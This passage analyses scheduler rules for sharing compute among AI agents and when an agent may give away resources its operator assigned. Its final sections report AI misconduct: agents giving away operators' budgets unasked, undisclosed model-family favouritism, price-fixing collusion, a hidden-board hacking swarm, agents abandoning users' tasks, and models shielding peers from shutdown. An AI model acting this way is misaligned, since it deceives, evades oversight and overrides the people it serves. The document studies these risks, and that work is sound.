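Agents on a shared cluster usually report how much compute they want to a scheduler, which divides the pool by a fixed rule, rather than asking one another for help. Some rules use only the current round's reports, while others also count what each agent has used or lent before. The choice between these two kinds of rule, which computer scientists have studied with proofs, is close to the choice between need-based and debt-based sharing.

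The comparison is only an analogy, because these rules respond to reported demand. They treat an agent that wants ten more drafts of a finished report the same as one about to miss a deadline. Allocating by current demand alone is need-based only if the agents' demands reflect real needs.

### Starting afresh each round

Many schedulers use max-min fairness, which makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, without giving any agent more than it asked for. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2022) gives an example with one unit of compute and three agents that want 1/4, 3/8 and 1. The first gets its 1/4, and the other two split the rest at 3/8 each, which satisfies the second but not the third. Under static max-min fairness, the scheduler repeats this calculation every round and ignores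 earlier rounds.

Suppose that each agent contributes some units to the pool and has no use for units beyond its demand. Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Proportional Sharing*, prove that static max-min fairness then has three useful properties:

- It is Pareto efficient: no agent could get more useful compute without another getting less, so no unit sits idle while somebody wants it.
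- It provides sharing incentives: each agent does at least as well in the pool as it would with only its own units.
- It is strategyproof. Overstating demand brings an agent only units it can't use. Understating it gives up useful units and earns nothing later, because the next round starts afresh.

This is very close to the need-based rule, except that it uses demand instead of need. An agent keeps its own units as long as it can use them, any surplus goes to agents that are short, and nobody owes anything afterwards.

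*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) shows what can go wrong. Three agents contribute one unit each. A and B want two units in every round, while C wants none in the first two rounds and six in the third. The last column shows LendRecoup, Zahedi and Freeman's rule for repaying lenders.

| Agent | Demand by round | Total without sharing | Total under static max-min | Total under LendRecoup |
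|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3 |
| C | 0, 0, 6 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |

Sharing raises total useful compute from seven units to nine. Under static max-min, A and B get the two extra units, and C gets no more than if it had stayed out of the pool. Under LendRecoup, C gets both extra units, and A and B gain only by getting some of their compute earlier. In larger pools, the gap between agents with the same average demand can grow in proportion to the number of agents.

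Under osotua, having lent two units would not entitle C to better treatment, since a need-based gift creates no claim. But C could still complain on grounds of need. Max-min fairness equalises what agents receive rather than their shortfalls, so all three get the same amount in the third round, although C is five units short and A and B are one unit short each.

### Counting what agents have used

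The simplest way to add memory is dynamic max-min fairness, where the scheduler gives priority to the agents with the lowest total use so far. In the example, A and B have each used three units after two rounds and C has used none, so C gets all three units in the third round and everyone ends with three.

This rule counts all use, however, including an agent's use of its own units. Freeman and colleagues describe three agents that contribute three units each. In each of the first nine rounds, they want one, two and six units respectively, and they get them. In the tenth round, the first two agents want nine each and the third wants six. The first agent has used nine units so far, the second 18 and the third 54, so the first gets the entire pool and catches up with the second. The second agent gets nothing, although it lent a unit in each earlier round and could have used its own three now.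 It would have done better alone, so dynamic max-min doesn't provide sharing incentives.

*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) limits this problem with a scheduler that guarantees each agent part of its fair share in every round. Agents get free credits for the part that isn't guaranteed, and they earn another credit whenever somebody borrows a guaranteed unit they aren't using. An agent spends one credit for each unit it takes beyond the guarantee, and when too many agents want one, those with the most credits come first. In one example, three users with the same average demand share six units per round for five rounds. Static max-min gives one user ten units in total and another five, while Karma, with half of each share guaranteed, gives every user eight.

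The size of the guarantee determines how much an agent's history can reduce its current share. If Karma guaranteed half a unit to each agent in the example of A, B and C, A and B would get half a unit each in the third round and C would get two. Their totals over the three rounds would be 3.5, 3.5 and 2. With a full guarantee, an agent could always use its own units, and credits would only affect who got the surplus.

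### Counting what agents have lent

LendRecoup counts only lending and borrowing. An agent earns one credit for each unit it lends and loses one for each unit it borrows. In each round, it is entitled to its own units plus its credits, or minus its debts. When compute is short, the scheduler first meets demands up to these entitlements. If the pool can't cover them all, the scheduler divides the units as evenly as the entitlements allow. Any remaining units go to the agents that have used the least relative to what they contributed.

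In the ten-round example, LendRecoup would split the last nine units equally between the first two agents, since both are owed far more than they could receive. The third agent would get nothing because it had borrowed 27 units over the previous nine rounds.

LendRecoup satisfies a condition that Zahedi and Freeman call credit fairness. A rule is credit fair if somebody could keep a ledger of credits alongside it that meets five requirements:

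- Lenders can't lose credits and borrowers can't gain them, and no balance changes by more than the number of units lent or borrowed.
- An agent gains at least one credit for each of its units that the others put to use.
- The total number of credits never grows.
- An agent without debts gets at least its own units if it wants them, while a debtor may lose as many of its own units as it owes.
- No agent gets more than its entitlement while another gets less than its entitlement and still wants more.

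Zahedi and Freeman prove that any rule that is both credit fair and Pareto efficient also provides sharing incentives. But this guarantee applies only to totals, so a lender can still collect at a very bad time for the borrower. In the third round of the first example, A and B lose even the units they contributed. If each needs one unit per round to keep a service running, both services fail in that round, although neither agent is worse off in total than if it had never shared. The simulated herders never had to repay at such a time.

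LendRecoup also does not distinguish bad luck from greed. An agent that borrowed heavily because its jobs kept crashing has the same debt, and the same reduced entitlement, as one that borrowed the same amount to run needless searches.

All these ledgers also need a policy for newcomers. Karma gives each new user the current average number of credits, which seems fair to honest newcomers but lets an operator escape a low balance by restarting its agent under a new name.

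### Why agents might understate demand

When a scheduler rewards past lending, an agent may gain by pretending not to want compute. Zahedi and Freeman show this with another example, in which A, B and C contribute one unit each. Their demands are in the first three rows.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's demand | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
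| B's demand | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| C's demand | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| What A gets if honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| What A gets if it reports 0 in round 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

If A is honest, B borrows C's unit in the first round, so C has first claim on the spare unit in the second. By the fifth round, A has lent two units and wants three. But B has no debts and can keep its own unit, which leaves two for A.

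If A reports no demand in the first round, B takes all three units and goes two units into debt. A has earned a credit, so it splits the second round's units equally with C. In the fifth round, B still owes one unit and loses its claim to its own unit, so A gets all three. By lying, A loses one unit in the first round and gains one and a half later. A's net gain of half a unit comes out of C's share.

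This is how Zahedi and Freeman prove that no anonymous rule can be strategyproof, credit fair and Pareto efficient all at once. A rule is anonymous if it ignores who the agents are, so that two agents who swapped their reports would also swap their allocations. In this example, any anonymous rule that is credit fair and efficient must give A the amounts in the table, so A gains by lying under every such rule. A scheduler can have any two of the three properties:

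| Rule | Pareto efficient | Strategyproof | Credit fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static max-min | Yes | Yes | No |
| LendRecoup | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each agent keeps its own units | No | Yes | Yes |

Whether a rule that treats some agents differently could have all three is an open question.

A's lie is the reverse of greedy cheating, and it is risky. If B turns out to want nothing in the fifth round, an honest A gets three units in that round and five in total, while a dishonest A still has only 4.5. To profit from the lie, A has to predict what the others will want several rounds ahead.

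Dynamic max-min fairness also limits how much agents can gain from such lies. Fikioris and colleagues prove that agents never gain by overstating demand under this scheme, and that no misreport can raise an agent's total by more than half. They also construct a case where the gain is about 41%. Vuppalapati and colleagues find the same upper limit for Karma when it guarantees no minimum share. They also calculate that a lie based on a wrong guess can divide the liar's useful compute by as much as (n + 2)/2 in a pool of n users, which is 51 in a pool of 100. A group that coordinates its lies can at most double what it gets.

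These results are reassuring for a pool of strangers, but less so if one operator runs half the agents, because that operator knows much of the future demand and can time its agents' reports accordingly. LendRecoup instead ensures that no agent can gain in the current round by misreporting in that round, so an agent that will exist for only one round has no reason to lie. But its operator may have a reason if the agent's credits pass to a successor. Persistent accounts make it easier to sustain giving among short-lived agents, but they also make this kind of planning possible.

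### What memory changed in tests on real demand

Zahedi and Freeman compared the rules using records of a Google cluster from May 2011. They set each agent's contribution equal to its average demand, simulated 50 agents over 500 rounds of 15 minutes, and repeated this 50 times. The last column of the table shows the useful compute of the worst-off agent divided by that of the best-off, after adjusting for what each contributed, so 1 would mean equality.

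| Rule | Agents worse off than alone | Worst-off agent's useful compute, compared with being alone | Equality of useful compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static max-min | 0% | 100% | 0.08 |
| Dynamic max-min | 35.8% | 96% | 0.40 |
| Karma, half of each share guaranteed | 36.5% | 96% | 0.39 |
| LendRecoup | 0% | 100% | 0.26 |

All four rules are Pareto efficient, so they produced the same total amount of useful compute, and memory changed only who got it. Dynamic max-min and Karma made the agents most equal, but they left more than a third of them worse off than if they had never joined. The losses were small, about 4% for the worst-off agent, but an operator might withdraw from a pool that leaves it with less. LendRecoup avoided these losses and was much more equal than static max-min.

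The differences almost disappear on another measure. Zahedi and Freeman divided each agent's useful compute by what it would have had alone, then compared the lowest ratio with the median. The result was between 0.83 and 0.87 under all four rules. The case for memory therefore depends partly on whether agents that contribute equally should end up with equal amounts or whether it is enough that each benefits from joining.

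Vuppalapati and colleagues tested Karma on the changing memory demands of 100 customers of Snowflake, a database company. The best-served customer received four times as much as the worst-served one under static max-min, and 1.5 times as much under Karma. Both rules used about 95% of the memory. The researchers also made some customers hoard memory by always claiming at least their fair share. When these customers started reporting their demand honestly, the share of it that Karma met rose by 17% to 60%, because they earned credits by lending what they didn't need.

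### When an agent can always use more

Static max-min is strategyproof only if compute beyond an agent's stated demand is worthless to it. Freeman and colleagues also studied agents that benefit less from extra units. For example, an agent with no urgent work left might run duplicates of its tasks in case one fails.

Suppose a unit of compute is worth 10 when used for urgent work and 1 otherwise. Two agents contribute one unit each. The first has enough urgent work for two units, and the second has none. Static max-min gives both units to the first agent, so the second loses a unit that was worth 1 to it. If the second agent falsely reports an urgent demand for one unit, it keeps that unit, and the first agent loses 10.

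No rule can fix this without wasting some compute. Suppose neither agent has urgent work. An efficient rule must still hand out both units, so at least one agent gets fewer than two. If that agent falsely claims two units of urgent work, the rule must give it both. Freeman and colleagues conclude that no efficient rule is strategyproof when extra units have any value. Efficiency also rules out sharing incentives, since it may require an agent without urgent work to give up everything it contributed.

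Many AI agents can always run another search or spend longer reasoning, so they have some reason to claim compute that another agent needs badly. The models that Cassel and colleagues tested often gave away capacity they could have used themselves, but a scheduler can't rely on this when the agents belong to competing operators.

An operator can set a clear limit on an agent's demand by telling it when to stop, for instance after writing three versions of a program. Charging for each unit of compute would also work if the charge exceeded the value of the extra reasoning. However, a clear limit mostly benefits the pool's other users, so an operator that cares only about its own results may prefer to leave the instruction vague.

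Keeping a record of what agents give and take can remove the incentive to lie in this case. Under Freeman and colleagues' flexible lending rule, each agent starts with one token for every unit it will contribute over the whole period and spends one for each unit it receives, even if it has no urgent use for that unit. An agent's reports therefore can't change how many units it receives in total. Lying can change only when the units arrive, and Freeman and colleagues prove that it never gives the agent a better schedule.

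A ledger's effect on honesty depends on whether extra compute has any value. If it has none, agents already do best by reporting their demand honestly under a memoryless rule, and rewarding past lending gives them an incentive to understate it. If extra compute has value, the memoryless rule gives agents an incentive to overstate their demand, and a strict token budget removes that incentive.

A strict budget also leaves some urgent demand unmet. In one of the researchers' examples, three agents contribute one unit each for four rounds, so each has four tokens. One agent uses three units in the first round and one in the second. It needs another unit in the third round but has no tokens left. The scheduler has to give all three units to the other two agents, which need only one between them. A need-based rule would have given the first agent its unit and still met the other agents' urgent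 demand.

Flexible lending guarantees each agent only half of the urgent work it could have done alone, though in simulations agents kept at least 98% of the benefit they would have had without sharing. It also approaches full efficiency over many rounds if the agents are alike and their demands in one round don't depend on those in another. For agents that insist on doing no worse than alone, Freeman and colleagues suggest a stricter loan, in which agents borrow for one or two rounds and repay over the same number of rounds. Because the scheduler ignores reports during repayment, agents do best by reporting their needs honestly, but a borrower with urgent work must still repay on schedule.

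### Bidding with credits

These rules account only crudely for how much a unit of compute matters to an agent. At most, they distinguish urgent work from everything else. A scheduler could have each agent report how urgent its work is, but if agents can exaggerate without penalty, the scheduler might do just as well by choosing at random.

In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) analyse a way to make agents' claims of urgency meaningful. Agents bid for a resource with credits that they can't buy or sell, and the winner gives credits to the agents that gave way. These credits are also called karma, although the Karma scheduler involves no bidding. An agent can still exaggerate its urgency, but then it has fewer credits for later rounds.

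Because nobody can buy credits, a rich operator can't simply outbid a poor one. But if every new agent receives a starting balance, an operator could get more credits by registering more agents, so the pool would have to issue credits to operators rather than to agents.

American food banks already use a similar system. They bid for donated food with credits called shares, and every evening the system redistributes the day's payments among them. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system has increased participation and helped donations move more freely.

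The same paper reports an experiment in which 400 people recruited online played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds, starting with nine credits each. In each round, the software paired them at random, privately told each person how urgent the round was for them, and gave them ten seconds to bid. The higher bidder won points equal to their urgency and paid their bid, and the group shared the payments equally. An ordinary round was worth one point. An urgent round was worth five points and came up half the time for half of the groups, while for the rest it was worth nine points and came up a quarter of the time.

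About 90% of participants scored higher than they would have on average if a coin toss had decided each round. Most of the rest had stopped taking part. The median improvement over a coin toss was about 11% in the first half of the game and 12% in the second. If the person with the more urgent round had always won, the improvement would have been much larger, averaging a third in groups with frequent urgent rounds and a half in groups with rare ones.

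The main mistake was bidding too much in ordinary rounds. People who did this resembled greedy cheats, but they hurt themselves, because they had less to bid when a round really mattered. Still, people whose bids differed from the theoretical best by one credit on average did almost as well as theory predicts, and people who were off by three or four still gained. Limiting everyone to two choices, bidding half of their credits or nothing, made no clear difference. An AI agent could therefore probably manage with a very simple bidding rule, although the experiment tested only people.

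Even someone who bids perfectly can use up their credits on several urgent rounds in a row, then lose the next urgent round to someone for whom it is ordinary. The problem is milder than for indebted borrowers in the herding simulations because everyone receives a share of the payments after each round, but those credits may still arrive too late.

### Guarantees against hostile bidders

An agent might also worry that other agents will work together to outbid it. Researchers measure how well it is protected by comparing what it gets with the most it could hope for from its fair share. If an agent is entitled to a tenth of 1,000 rounds, its ideal is to have the resource in the 100 rounds when it values the resource most.

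A simple argument shows that the agent can guarantee itself about half of this ideal. Suppose the agents have 1,000 credits in total, this agent has 100 of them, and the minimum price is two credits. The other agents have 900 credits, so they can win at most 450 rounds, however they bid. If this agent bids two credits in each of its 100 best rounds, the others can't tell which rounds those are and will block fewer than half of them on average. Its own credits are enough to win 50. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness* (Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos, 2023) obtained the same guarantee of half without bidding, by giving each round to whichever of the agents requesting it had won least so far relative to its fair share.

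Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, raised the guarantee to about 59% by making bids unpredictable. When an agent always bids the same amount, its opponents know how much they need to bid to beat it. Here the agent instead bids a random amount between zero and about 2.4 credits in each of its best rounds, and there is no minimum price. The guarantee holds whatever the other agents do, even if they use all their credits to harm it.

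When there are many agents, no rule can guarantee each of them more than about 63%, because their best rounds sometimes coincide. Suppose ten agents each have an urgent job in a tenth of the rounds, at random. At least one has an urgent job in only about 65% of rounds, and the resource is useless in the rest. With more agents, the 65% falls towards 63%.

Unpredictable bidding protects an agent against the worst case, but it may not be the best response to ordinary self-interested agents. Lin, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) designed a rule under which one strategy does both in *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem*. Each agent has a limited number of bids and chooses only when to use them, and a lottery with fixed odds picks a winner among the bidders. The strategy is to bid in the rounds the agent values most until its bids run out. If everyone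 does this over a long enough period, no agent can gain by doing anything else, and each gets at least 63% of its ideal. If all the others conspire against one agent, it still gets half. Dynamic max-min can't match this, because even with two agents there may be no stable outcome in which each asks whenever its need passes a fixed level.

Both of these 2025 results assume that an agent's urgency in one round is independent of its urgency in the next, which describes many shocks poorly. An agent that loses a day's work to a crash may need the resource for 20 rounds in a row, and its opponents could then see when to bid against it. The guarantees are also averages over many rounds. Winning 59 of its 100 most important rounds may be enough for an agent that can make up for a lost round later, but it is very little protection for an agent that fails permanently if it misses a single deadline.

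## When may an AI agent give away resources assigned to it?

Operators that join a shared pool accept the scheduler's rules in advance, but an agent that gets a direct request for help may have no such rules to follow. A Maasai herder who is asked for help gives from his own herd, and his family bears the loss if he gives too many cattle. An AI agent usually gives away capacity or money that its operator supplied, so the operator bears the loss and may never hear about the gift.

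### When one operator owns both agents

An operator that runs both agents cares about their combined results, so the agent holding a resource should transfer it if doing so adds more value to the requester's work than it takes from the holder's.

In the capacity experiment by Cassel and colleagues, 12,000 units can complete either 12 of the requester's test batches or 1.5 of the holder's. Suppose that half a batch is worthless, so the holder loses two batches by giving the units away. If each of the requester's batches is worth 1 to the operator, the transfer benefits the operator only if each of the holder's is worth less than 6. If the holder's batches are also worth 1 each, the operator gains 10. If they are worth 10 each, perhaps because the holder is testing a security fix due tonight while the requester tests a help page, the operator loses 8. The requester's need is the same in both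 cases, since it has no capacity and 12 batches waiting.

A smaller transfer is sometimes better. If the holder gives away 8,000 units, it completes one fewer batch and the requester completes eight more. If it gives away another 4,000, it loses a second batch and the requester completes only four more.

| Value of each of the holder's batches | Net gain from giving 8,000 units | Net gain from giving 12,000 units |
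|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | −2 |
| 10 | −2 | −8 |

When V is between 4 and 8, the operator does best if the holder gives 8,000 units, which covers only part of the requester's shortfall. The holders in the experiment usually covered the full shortfall, although nobody had told them what any batch was worth.

Need still helps the operator judge where units would be most useful. Agents tend to do their most important work first, so an agent that can't start at all probably has more valuable work waiting than one that is down to its last few tasks. An agent that gave away units last week and still met its deadlines probably had more than it needed, so a sensible operator might cut its budget this week, even though a ledger would entitle it to more. Similarly, repaying a loan between two agents with the same operator makes sense only if the lender now has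 the better use for the units.

The agents often won't know these values, and the operator may have divided the budget for reasons it didn't explain. The operator can at least tell them who decides. Cassel and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.8 holding the test capacity. Opus gave capacity away nearly every time when told that "deciding how capacity is allocated across the lanes is part of your role", and hardly ever when told that it was responsible for its own service and should get through that service's backlog. This is good evidence that instructions can determine how much an agent shares, at least for Opus.

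Without such an instruction, copies of one model can disagree about their authority. In the budget experiment, where two purchasing desks served one department, one copy of Opus reasoned that "the right frame is departmental welfare rather than desk-level selfishness" and sent the money. Another reasoned that "the department funded me specifically to finish my list" and kept it. Both readings are defensible, but the refusal left the department with six of the 14 items it wanted when it could have had 13. Unless the one item it would have gone without mattered a great deal, this wasted a common budget. An agent with time could avoid the problem by showing its operator the figures and asking whether to send the money.

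### When the agents have different operators

If two separate companies own the testing services, one company gains the 12 batches that the transfer completes and the other loses two. The agent that held the resources has donated them without its operator's consent. An employee who let another firm use the company's machines for free could hardly defend the decision by showing that the other firm used them more efficiently.

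This is the main argument for requiring authority. Another is that an operator can't easily predict how much its agent will give away. Holders in the experiments often gave without instructions to share, and a name or a desperate tone could change their answer.

Payment can turn the donation into a trade. If all batches are worth 1, the requester's company gains 12 and the holder's loses 2, so any payment between 2 and 12 leaves both better off. Repaying in capacity is harder, because the holder needs 16,000 units to run its two lost batches later. If the requester is still short then, it could use those units to run 16 batches of its own, more than the 12 it gained from the loan. A loan of capacity therefore helps both companies only if the requester will later have units to spare or less valuable work to do with them. The requester needs authority too, because promising repayment puts its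 operator in debt.

For small amounts, though, getting permission and collecting repayment may cost more than the help. An agent that needs a processor for three minutes can't wait half an hour for someone to approve the request. Suppose two operators each have an agent that runs short in 10% of periods, independently of the other. Each unit of help costs the giver $1 and saves the recipient $20. Each agent is short while the other isn't in 9% of periods, so each operator can expect to receive help worth $1.80 per period and spend $0.09 giving it. If recording and settling each loan cost $2, the bookkeeping would cost twice as much as the help.

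The two operators could instead sign a standing agreement that lets their agents give small amounts without asking permission first or expecting anything back. An agent that gives under the agreement is carrying out its operator's decision. The arrangement resembles osotua, except that the partners are the operators rather than the agents.

An agreement like this has to benefit every operator that signs it, and it won't if one of them runs short much more often than the other. Suppose one operator's agent runs short in half of all periods and the other's in only 2%. The more reliable operator gives in 49% of periods and loses an average of 0.49 per period. It receives help in only 1% of periods, which gains it an average of 0.2 per period, so it would be better off outside the agreement. A herder may accept such a partnership for decades because the cattle are his to give, but an agent can't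 make that choice for a client. Limiting the reliable operator's gifts to 15 in every 100 periods would reduce its average loss to 0.15 per period and make the agreement worthwhile again. Someone would have to keep count of the gifts, which brings back some account-keeping, but nobody would owe anything.

It also matters whether the resource expires. An idle slot in a reservation that ends tonight will be worth nothing to the agent's operator tomorrow, so refusing to share it is usually a waste. Unspent money doesn't expire, so what a purchasing agent has left after buying everything on its list is still valuable to its operator.

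### What developers tell their models

Where operators have no agreement, an agent has to rely on its instructions and training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, from those whose interests it should only consider, such as third parties in a conversation. Another company's agent asking for compute would ordinarily be a third party, so Claude should consider its interests but has no duty to obey it.

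The constitution also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, but by helpfulness it usually means helping principals, so refusing to give a stranger part of a client's budget isn't unhelpful in that sense. Its programming example is a better guide. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, an agent that sees a better use for its capacity should tell its operator and let the operator decide. The constitution also says Claude should respect an operator's reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification, which would cover a decision not to share.

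Cassel and colleagues quote a line from the constitution saying that Claude, when dealing with other AI systems, should "maintain the core values and judgment that guide its interactions with humans." By that standard, Claude should not favor a stranger's agent just because it also runs on Claude.

OpenAI's guidance also points towards caution. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, since updated, lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in details that their instructions leave out, while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Sending part of a client's budget to another company would be hard to justify as a detail, especially if the agent can't reverse the transfer. Moving capacity between two services with the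 same owner is easier to justify, provided the agent has good reason to think the owner would approve.

An agent might also have a moral reason to give if the requester itself could be harmed. *Inter-AI Morality* (Caviola and colleagues, 2026) proposes a field of research on how AI systems treat one another and how they ought to. According to Cassel and colleagues, its questions include how an AI's regard for others changes with what it must give up to help, and which recipients get that regard. Cambridge Digital Minds, whose *Inter-AI Morality Prize* Caviola helps to judge, argues that if AI systems can have lives that go better or worse, the way they treat one another matters to them directly. The competition opened in late November 2026 and invites proposals for norms of conduct between AIs, so the norms are not yet settled.

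Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, says in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that AIs don't feel or suffer and that developers must not train them to act as though they do. If he is right, an agent's need matters only because people are waiting for its work.

This disagreement may make little difference to sharing. Even if an AI agent can be harmed, it isn't clear that running out of tokens harms it. Cassel and colleagues assume that completing a task is good for a model, but they admit that they can't be certain. Even if the requester's welfare is at stake, that doesn't entitle another agent to give away the budget it was assigned. People may give their own money to a stranger in distress, but they need permission to give away their employer's money, except in an emergency.

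### Fairness to the clients behind the agents

An agent with the authority to give resources away still has to decide who should receive them. Cassel and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent negotiates with customers' agents. If the lender's agent offers less credit to GPT agents than to Claude agents, it treats the customers who sent the GPT agents unfairly.

The same could happen under a standing agreement. Suppose holders granted requests at the rates at which Opus gave money to requesters labeled Claude (55%) and GPT-5.5 (21%). Help otherwise worth 1.8 per period to each operator would then be worth about 0.99 to the one using Claude and 0.37 to the one using GPT-5.5, though both had signed the same terms.

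A model may have better grounds to trust an agent that reasons as it does, which could justify favouring its own model family. One Opus holder remarked that the requester ran on the same model and that its proposal seemed honest. But a displayed name is poor evidence of how an agent reasons, and an agent that can choose its own label could exploit the trust. Opus rated both models at about 75 out of 100, so greater confidence in Claude's ability doesn't explain the preference.

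Clients can't count on the agent to reveal the bias. Across all their experiments, when the other agent was also a Claude model, Cassel and colleagues looked for signs of the bias in what Opus wrote and in summaries of its reasoning. In about 10% of these transcripts, Opus acknowledged that the other agent's identity had influenced it, and in 71% it didn't mention that identity. An easy precaution is to show holders which operator a requester works for but not which model it runs on. Opus responded to the model name it was shown rather than to the requester's real model, so hiding the name might remove most of the bias.

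### When mutual aid becomes collusion

An agreement can be fair to every operator that signs it and still harm other people. In an experiment by Anthropic, between three and eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny. Each seller helped the others by not undercutting them, and buyers would have paid more as a result. A standing agreement to share resources therefore also needs to be checked for losses to anyone outside it. Making transfers public may help outsiders check, but the price-matching shows that agents can collude even when their actions are public.

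*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two purchasing desks that use a shared budget badly are an example of miscoordination. Making agents more willing to help one another would reduce that kind of waste but could also make collusion easier. Cassel and colleagues point to the paper's warning that many safety methods depend on AI systems not cooperating, as when one model checks another's work. Operators should probably keep a monitor out of any sharing arrangement with the agents it monitors.

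In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses a case where mutual aid went badly wrong. A swarm of OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. They set up a hidden message board where they shared ways of breaking in. Cassel and colleagues report that roughly 700 agents took part, and that METR, an evaluation organisation, found that they joined from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some risked their own test scores to try techniques for the others.

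The way the agents treated one another looks a lot like need-based giving. Agents helped peers that were stuck, even though helping put them at a disadvantage. Commentators disagree about whether altruism was the cause. Conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. Still, the incident shows that generosity between agents is not evidence that they are serving their operators.

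Agents can also give away their users' interests while settling a dispute. Anthropic told three Claude agents to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents often sabotaged each other's work. But in several runs, agents running on Claude Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version performed best. The losers conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. That was better than sabotage, but no user had authorised an agent to abandon its task if it lost a contest. The agent working in Rust had also looked for measures that would seem neutral while favouring its own version. Agents in other runs called a truce and asked a human to step in, which left the decision with someone entitled to make it.

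Unlike a drought, an agent's shortage may be deliberate. An operator may cut an agent's token budget because the agent has been wasting tokens or because the operator wants it to stop. A holder that makes up the difference overrules that decision. This danger is realistic, since Cassel and colleagues report that all eight models in *Peer Preservation* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) acted to protect another model from shutdown. Before giving, a holder should therefore find out whether the requester has suffered a shock or reached a limit that somebody set on purpose.

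Developers can't remove these risks simply by training agents to be less obliging. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them defer to one another, which contributed to the Hugging Face attack. But after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and do well in business, Claude lied to rivals, threatened them and formed illegal cartels with them in a simulated market. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.
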